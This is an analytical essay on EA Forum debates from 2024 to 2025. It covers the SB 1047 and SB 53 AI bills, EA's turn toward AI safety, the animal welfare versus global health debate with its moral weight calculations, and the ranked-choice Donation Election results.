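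| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" against critical harm | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports go to | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
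| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 at first required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them to satisfy opponents. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. So California kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules but dropped its general duty of care. Outsiders can now read a company's safety plan, but the law does not forbid the company from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

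### Whose bill was it?

After the veto, a writer at Alliance for the Future, which had campaigned against SB 1047, linked the Center for AI Safety to the EA donors Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Opponents used such links to argue that the bill served a small, well-funded ideology.

The supporters' account partly confirms this. In *SB 1047 our side of the story*, Scott Alexander recalled that someone had asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out in the car what to say, and a few months later learned that the senator had been thinking hard about how to help. Alexander took the rest of his account from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it is not neutral. It describes a few people persuading a politician, which is how much legislation starts. The journalist at *The Nation*, who favoured the bill, also described the Center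 for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a co-author.

The charge is a much weaker explanation of why the bill got so far. The bill had two other sponsors, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. By the end, its supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other large unions, more than 70 academic researchers and over 120 employees of leading AI companies. The Senate had passed the first version 32 to 1. The opponents also had interests of their own. The AI industry was almost united against the bill, and some members of Congress who asked for a veto had received a lot of money from technology companies.

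Supporting the bill also did not require the movement's more unusual beliefs. A voter who has never thought about human extinction can still want companies to prevent a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage. In fact, the May post, whose author was most worried about AIs escaping human control, argued that the bill should cover fewer dangers.

The attack was predictable. In 2023, a commenter on Ben West's post about the future of EA had asked what would happen when the movement needed public support for AI regulation and technology companies had every reason to remind people of Bankman-Fried.

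### Drifting apart

West's post divided the movement's history into waves. In the first, people mainly gave money to global health charities. In the second, students and young professionals chose careers on the basis of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He thought a third wave might be starting, because the movement had less money after FTX collapsed and the public had begun to worry about AI. He sketched three possibilities. EA might become a mass campaign for AI regulation. AI safety might become mainstream and separate from EA, which would move on to stranger subjects such as digital sentience. Or AI safety might separate from EA, and EA might return to donations. He didn't claim that any of these was likely. One commenter pointed out that most EA money had gone to global health all along.

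For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about safety had helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which now compete with one another. Daniel Filan compared this to the three biggest oil companies all being founded by people worried about climate change.

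McLean chose his experts informally, and not all of them discussed every subject, so these numbers don't measure opinion in the field. But several of their criticisms bear on SB 1047. Three said the community had neglected public outreach and government for too long. Holly Elmore, who later co-wrote the August appeal to Californians, thought technical researchers had hoped the solution would be the kind of work they enjoyed. Richard Ngo thought the community sought too much money and influence, and would earn more trust by explaining the risks openly. The coalition behind SB 1047 was a step away from insularity, though some critics saw it as a threat. Dean Ball, a policy writer, feared in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the bill's supporters would join unions and technology critics in seeking much broader regulation.

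As AI safety entered politics, people in the field had reasons to drop the EA label. In July, Young (2024) asked how the movement had changed its mind, in *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed*. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, gave the most popular answer, with 174 karma. He described people removing "effective altruism" from their LinkedIn profiles and admitting at most to being "EA-adjacent" while taking meetings in Washington. Longtermism felt antiquated to him because people now expected AI to become dangerous within ten years. A user called Sarah Levin objected that these were changes in tactics and funding, with hardly any new ideas.

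JWS, who had opposed the AI welfare proposition earlier that month, went further and declared longtermism "dead" as a driving idea for EA. JWS argued that if AI might kill everyone within decades, people can justify preventing it without appealing to distant generations. Jamie Harris asked whether JWS meant that people had stopped believing in longtermism, that it no longer affected decisions, or just that it was bad publicity. JWS was most confident about the bad publicity, saying that MacAskill's book had come out shortly before FTX collapsed, press coverage was nearly all hostile, and no prominent figure still defended the idea in public. Harris replied that 80,000 Hours defended it, and that longtermism still seemed crucial to many decisions about priorities.

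Harris was right to separate these questions. Protecting people alive today is enough to justify a great deal of work on AI safety. It may not be enough to justify ranking a small reduction in extinction risk above proven ways of saving children from malaria, and that comparison often depends on how much future generations count. AI safety organisations can avoid the comparison when they talk to legislators, but effective altruism has to make it because the movement allocates money between causes.

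### Can effective altruism still help?

In 2025 the Forum's staff reposted a Substack essay by someone who feared that people were forgetting the comparison altogether. 80,000 Hours had moved its focus to AI, and local EA groups were turning into AI safety groups. The essayist described a retreat, with some details fictionalised, where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan and people responded with polite puzzlement to a talk about giving away part of one's salary. The essayist had also met people who had completed a well-known AI safety course, apparently without hearing that AI might cause human extinction.

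The essayist accepted that organisations need allies and sometimes have to play down their origins, but worried that people who pursue influence for long enough forget what they wanted it for. A commenter described three ways this could happen. An organisation might always postpone using its influence so that it can gain more. It might hire outsiders whose values slowly replace the founders'. Or its staff might keep seeking status, as they always had, in circles that no longer reward reducing extinction risk. The commenter guessed that this last way was the most common. This is not evidence that AI safety organisations had drifted, and the essayist thought most of their compromises were still sensible.

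In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill wanted EA to help society as a whole through the arrival of AGI, rather than fade away or return to global health, animals and donations. It would take up neglected problems such as AI welfare, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside its established causes, rising to 30% or more. This resembles West's scenario in which EA moves on to stranger subjects, except that MacAskill also wanted to keep AI safety and global health.

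He argued that technical AI safety already attracted plenty of people, with some starting pay packages worth around $1 million a year, while most of the newer fields had almost no way to train recruits. He admitted that those fields could not yet take many people, so most would have to work elsewhere and be ready to switch. He conceded that his case looks weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because preventing it would then matter more than almost anything else.

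MacAskill thought the movement should stop worrying so much about its image. He listed the "rightwing backlash" to SB 1047, along with FTX and the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI, as reasons why EA would be controversial whatever it did. "Rightwing" describes only some of the bill's opponents, who included Nancy Pelosi and other leading Democrats. His advice is also better suited to a movement that produces ideas than to a coalition trying to pass a bill like SB 1047, which needs votes and has good reason to care whether its allies mind being associated with EA.

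Some people in AI safety now want support from well beyond the movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a broader base may be the only way the field can get what it wants, and described a March protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office. EA's turn to AI also still has sceptics on the Forum. In the discussion under *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter wondered whether pride was making it hard to admit a mistake, but still doubted that the safety movement had changed the course of AI for the better. The commenter argued that films had spread the idea of dangerous superintelligence decades earlier, and that world leaders might have taken it up anyway. SB 53 partly answers this doubt, because it grew out of a bill that AI safety advocates had helped to write, but it mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

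## Animals, global health and the Donation Election

The October debate week was about two causes that the movement had funded for years, unlike the July debate, which was about a cause that hardly anyone worked on. From 7 to 13 October 2024, users voted on the statement that animal welfare would be a better use of an extra $100 million than global health. *Which arguments do you find compelling in debate week?* (Young, 2024) quotes a footnote explaining that the $100 million was a total, which a trust could spend immediately or over any period.

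On a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), the 564 votes averaged 0.70, according to the EA Forum's published data. People who explained their vote averaged 0.72, about the same as the rest. Only 79 people, or 14%, voted 0.25 or lower. Of the first three debate weeks, this one drew the most comments and took up the largest share of users' time.

A vote of 0.7 does not mean a user wanted to give animals $70 million. Leo, who had asked for a percentage scale in July, suggested a slider that would divide the money between the two causes. Tremlett thought having to give an exact figure would discourage people from voting. On the debate's second day, Will Howard (2024) called it "pretty one sided" in *What are the strongest arguments for the side you voted against*. He had voted strongly for animals himself, but meant only that moving some extra money to them looked worthwhile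 at present.

### Weighing a chicken against a person

Animal charities can reach far more individuals per dollar than health charities, so much of the debate was about how much each animal's experience counts. Rethink Priorities had published estimates of this in its Moral Weight Project. In *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Nick Laing (2024) reported that seven of the week's first 15 posts cited them.

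The project estimated each species' welfare range, the distance between the worst and best experiences an animal can have, as a fraction of the human range. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. They also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whatever the species. They listed about 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as fear-like behaviour, and searched the scientific literature to see which species had them. A species got no credit for a trait that nobody had studied in it.

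Laing found that multiplying the share of behavioural traits a species shows by its chance of being sentient gives figures close to the published medians. The median for chickens was 0.332, so on hedonist assumptions an hour of a chicken's worst pain counts about a third as much as an hour of a human's worst pain. The same ratio does not apply to saving lives, because chickens live much shorter lives than humans.

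In *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, a user called titotal (2024) used these numbers to compare campaigns against cages for egg-laying hens with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The unit was the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy human life lost to death or illness.

The calculation began with a 2019 report by Saulius Šimčikas. Campaigners had spent about $57 million on cage-free campaigns between 2005 and 2018 and won promises covering a flock of 310 million hens. Šimčikas expected companies to keep 64% of the promises, and the effects to last 15 years. titotal took a figure of 42 hens per dollar from the report's median estimates, then cut it by 40% because future campaigns will probably achieve less now that the easiest companies have agreed.

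The next step was to value the change for each hen. A caged hen spends about 323 hours of her laying life distressed at having no nest, compared with 16 hours for a cage-free hen. These hours come from the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how long farmed animals spend in pain and classed this distress as "disabling". Rethink Priorities valued a year of disabling pain at 2 to 10 DALYs. Adding the other kinds of pain gave about 0.24 DALYs per hen, before any adjustment for species. For $1,000, the whole calculation is roughly:

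1,000 × 42 × 0.6 × 0.24 × 0.332 ≈ 2,000 DALYs

The Against Malaria Foundation averts about 20 DALYs for the same money, so by this estimate the campaigns are about 100 times as cost-effective. But titotal also tried weighting animals by their number of neurons, and the advantage disappeared, because a chicken has about 250 million neurons and a human about 86 billion.

| DALYs averted per $1,000 | Rethink Priorities' weights | Neuron counts |
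|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,996 | 17 |
| Campaigns for meat chickens | 246 | 2.2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | about 20 | about 20 |

A Rethink Priorities report had estimated the advantage of cage-free campaigns at about 60 times. According to titotal, this estimate was lower because the model gave caged hens a longer laying life without adding any hours of suffering. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities did not know whether this was an oversight or deliberate caution, and called titotal's alternative sensible. Another user, Vasco Grilo, had estimated the advantage at 1,500 times, largely by weighting pain about ten times more heavily.

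How to value pain, in any species, therefore matters a great deal. In October's *Discussion Thread*, Emre Kaplan, who works in animal welfare, called this the core question. He wanted biologists, animal behaviour experts and human health experts to study it together rather than rely on a brief comparison of written descriptions of pain.

### Objections to the numbers

Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, identified four choices by Rethink Priorities that favoured animals. Its researchers were mostly sympathetic to animals from the start, assumed hedonism, and gave neuron counts hardly any weight. They also treated a trait as equal evidence of intense feeling in a pig and in a human, although human anxiety might be a larger experience than a pig's. Laing estimated that different choices could have made the weights 5 to 500 times lower, though he partly guessed the multipliers. On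 titotal's figures, dividing the weights by 5 leaves cage-free campaigns about 20 times as good as mosquito nets, and dividing by 500 makes them about a fifth as good.

Laing did not argue that any of the choices was wrong. Bob Fischer, a major contributor to the project, replied under Laing's post that the only question that mattered was whether they were. He said that to change the main result, a critic would need evidence that chickens feel pain much less intensely than humans, or a principled way to discount their behaviour. He added that even a 20% chance that animals have no welfare would not cut the estimates tenfold. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, who had briefly worked on the project, could not think of any philosopher or scientist who held that more neurons make experiences more intense. Laing asked whether anyone outside effective altruism had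 even studied the question.

Fischer's answer on neuron counts is good, but it does not resolve the problem of hedonism, as he partly acknowledged. He wrote that people who reject the project's ethical assumptions should not use its numbers as moral weights, but many Forum users were doing so when they compared charities.

A user called AGB turned this into a mathematical objection in *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* (2024), which earned 193 karma. People often argue that if animal charities are hundreds of times better on some plausible view, even a small chance that the view is right should decide the matter. AGB imagined two identical charities, A and B, each with an independent 50% chance of producing 1 unit of value per dollar and a 50% chance of producing 1,000. The expected ratio of B to A is

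0.25 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.001 ≈ 250

This seems to be an overwhelming reason to switch to B, but the same calculation also favours switching back to A. The expected *difference* between A and B is zero.

AGB then supposed a 50% chance that hedonism is true. If it is true, global health produces 1 unit of value and animal welfare 500. If it is false, global health produces 1,000 and animal welfare 1. Global health has the higher expected value, 500.5 against 250.5, even though animal welfare is 500 times better if hedonism is true. AGB cared about saving lives mainly because people want to live, a reason that hedonism leaves out.

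The mathematics is correct, but the figure of 1,000 is made up. A donor who thinks that saving a child is worth about the same whether or not hedonism is true can still use the multiplier. Michael St Jules also replied that animals may have desires and preferences, so they could matter a lot on views other than hedonism. AGB answered that lobbying for animals should be compared with the best advocacy in global health, not with mosquito nets. AGB estimated that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, raises about $10 for effective charities per dollar spent. After this and one other adjustment, AGB put the advantage of animal welfare at only about 3.3 times, still assuming hedonism.

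### Side effects and spending limits

Ariel Simnegar's *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare* (2024) responded to another argument for global health, that saving people has good long-run effects through population and economic growth. Simnegar replied that growth has also brought more factory farming, and that the number of farmed fish has risen nearly tenfold since 1990. Laing found this reply "chilling", because rich countries had caused much of the suffering and were now questioning growth for the poor. Simnegar still expected growth to be good overall, and would not have put all the world's charity into animals.

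In *Ways I see the global health -> animal welfare shift backfiring*, Henry Howard (2024) worried about how the public would react. People can refuse a mosquito net, but a ban on cages imposes costs on farmers and may raise the price of eggs. He expected opponents to mock campaigns for shrimp and insects, and thought the mockery would damage more moderate campaigns. He also doubted that research could measure animal suffering precisely enough to guide decisions.

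Ben Millwood replied that effective altruists had been working on animal welfare for more than a decade, so Howard could check whether these things had happened. In the discussion thread, Kaplan pointed out that cage-free referendums had always won with more than 60% of the vote, including 78% in Massachusetts, and that an EU petition against cages had collected 1.4 million signatures. He saw no sign that the work had made notable enemies for the movement. This is a good answer for hens, but it is less relevant to shrimp or to a much larger programme, which was what Howard had in mind.

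Abraham Rowe also worried about the size of the sum. He agreed with the statement but would have strongly disagreed if charities had to spend the $100 million within two years, because he thought animal groups were already wasting much of the roughly $200 million they received each year. Rethink Priorities' own portfolio tool usually favoured animals, but allocated nearly everything to global health if the user assumed that large sums lose their effect more slowly there. Will Howard was less concerned because $100 million over 10 to 20 years is only $5–10 million a year. The footnote allowed such slow spending, so Rowe's objection does not refute the statement, but it would matter to a donor who actually had $100 million to give.

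### Who had reason to take part

Some users told Tremlett privately that the debate was too combative and that it was unwise to display such a controversial side of the movement so publicly. He agreed that he could have framed the question less combatively, but he had held the debate partly because he thought the movement's views on animals were an important fact about it.

Forum user weeatquince (*weeatquince's Quick takes*, 2024) suspected that animal advocates had more incentive to write. Their field felt short of money and depended more on effective altruists, so a persuasive post might bring in donations. St Jules added that global health supporters tend to trust GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and have less reason to argue on the Forum. Another commenter replied that global health is the familiar cause and should have had plenty of voters anyway.

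These explanations apply more directly to the posts than to the votes, since voting takes only a few seconds. But voters read the posts, and AGB complained on the last day that many of the better arguments for global health had never appeared. The mean of 0.70 reflects the views of those who voted, after a lopsided exchange.

The argument about moral weights continued after the debate. In *Someone should commission new moral weights work in the next year* (2025), Laing asked for a second project that would start almost from scratch. In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, based on its own research.

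### Marginal Funding Week and the ballot

Three weeks after the debate, users began to discuss their own donations during the Forum's giving season, which ran from 4 November to 31 December. In Marginal Funding Week, which began on 11 November, organisations explained what they would do with additional donations. The Shrimp Welfare Project wrote that $55,000 would buy a machine to stun at least 120 million shrimp a year before slaughter. The EA Animal Welfare Fund had given out $3.7 million in 2024 and thought it could give $6.3 million the next year without lowering its standards, partly because Good Ventures had stopped funding some areas of animal welfare.

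Forty-six organisations took part, up from 19 in 2023. The main reason for the increase was probably a new rule in the *Giving Season 2024 Announcement* (2024), which required every candidate in the Donation Election to post or comment during the week. Candidates also had to be registered charities in the United States or Britain. One user called this restriction damaging and arbitrary, but staff said that giving to other charities involved too much legal and administrative work.

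Users and CEA paid into a fund, and voters decided which three charities would share it. Only people who had opened an account before 22 October could vote, according to Effective Ventures' *EA Forum Donation Election Fund 2024* (2024). From 18 November to 3 December, voters ranked as many candidates as they liked, and a banner showed the current leaders so that people could argue about them and change their votes.

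The software repeatedly eliminated the candidate with the fewest first choices and transferred each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining choice, until three candidates remained. *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) gives the figures below, except for the final votes, which are calculated from the prizes and the 359 ballots that ranked at least one winner.

| | First choices | Ballots ranking it anywhere | Final votes | Prize |
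|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 249 | 133 | $9,484 (37.0%) |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 251 | 116 | $8,271 (32.3%) |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 260 | 110 | $7,844 (30.6%) |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 187 | – | – |
| PauseAI US | 43 | 166 | – | – |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 24 | 192 | – | – |

Rethink Priorities won the largest share, although only 32 of the 485 voters ranked it first. Its other 101 final votes came from supporters of eliminated candidates. The Against Malaria Foundation was eliminated last, and 27 of its ballots went to Rethink Priorities, 11 to the Animal Welfare Fund and 10 to the Shrimp Welfare Project. Before that transfer the three had 106, 105 and 100 votes respectively, so Rethink Priorities' lead grew from one vote to 17. Rethink Priorities studies both human and animal causes, which probably made it an easy second choice for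 the malaria charity's supporters.

The result also depended on where the count stopped. With one more elimination, the Shrimp Welfare Project would have dropped out and most of its votes would have gone to the Animal Welfare Fund. If there had been a single prize, the Animal Welfare Fund would have won outright.

One commenter objected that counting only each voter's top remaining choice ignores most of what voters wrote on their ballots. A good compromise candidate can be eliminated early because few people put it first. The commenter recounted the votes using every preference between pairs of candidates and found the same three winners, but with the Shrimp Welfare Project first at 33.7%. Rethink Priorities had 33.2% and the Animal Welfare Fund 33.1%, though the commenter listed the Animal Welfare Fund second. Under this split, Rethink Priorities would have received about $1,000 less.

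PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, was the only one of the six leading candidates devoted to AI safety. It received nearly as many first choices as the Against Malaria Foundation but appeared on the fewest ballots of the six. Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, ten put it last, more than for any other candidate. The most popular post on the EA Forum's *Donation Election* page, with 181 karma, was *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, in which Michael Dickens recommended PauseAI US.

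### What the season raised and cost

The three prizes add up to $25,599. Users donated only about $15,000 of this, and matching funds made up the rest. CEA had promised to match the first $5,000, and EA Forum staff added a second $5,000 match near the end, though they saw only a 20% chance that donors would use all of it. If both matches were used in full, about $15,600 came from users. Staff also raised the published totals after finding a mistake in their matching calculations.

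In 2023, when voters distributed points among the candidates, 341 people took part and the winners shared $34,856. In 2024 the number of voters rose by 42%, while the prize money fell by more than a quarter. The 2023 fund had attracted a few more large donors, one of whom gave at least $5,000. Turnout dropped to 314 in 2025, under much the same rules. In *Donation Election Fund*, Tremlett (2025) again offered to match the first $5,000.

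The election also brought the candidates donations outside the fund. Cheng estimated these at $74,000 to $85,000 for 2024, but Tremlett thought this was probably much too low because it lacked important data from top candidates, including Rethink Priorities and the Animal Welfare Fund. The team had estimated that the 2023 season cost $30,000 to $35,000, mostly in staff time, and he expected 2024 to have cost about the same or slightly less.

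One commenter pointed out that most donors would probably have given the money anyway, to something less effective, so it doesn't follow that every dollar of cost produced about three dollars for charity. If all of them would have given anyway, the season paid for itself only if it made roughly $94,000 of donations about a third more valuable.

Tremlett cared more about improving donations through discussion than about raising money. By that standard the results were mixed. The number of posts about the season rose from 63 to 111, and the election's discussion thread drew 112 comments. But the Forum as a whole was quieter than in the 2023 season, with about 60 comments a day, down from 87.
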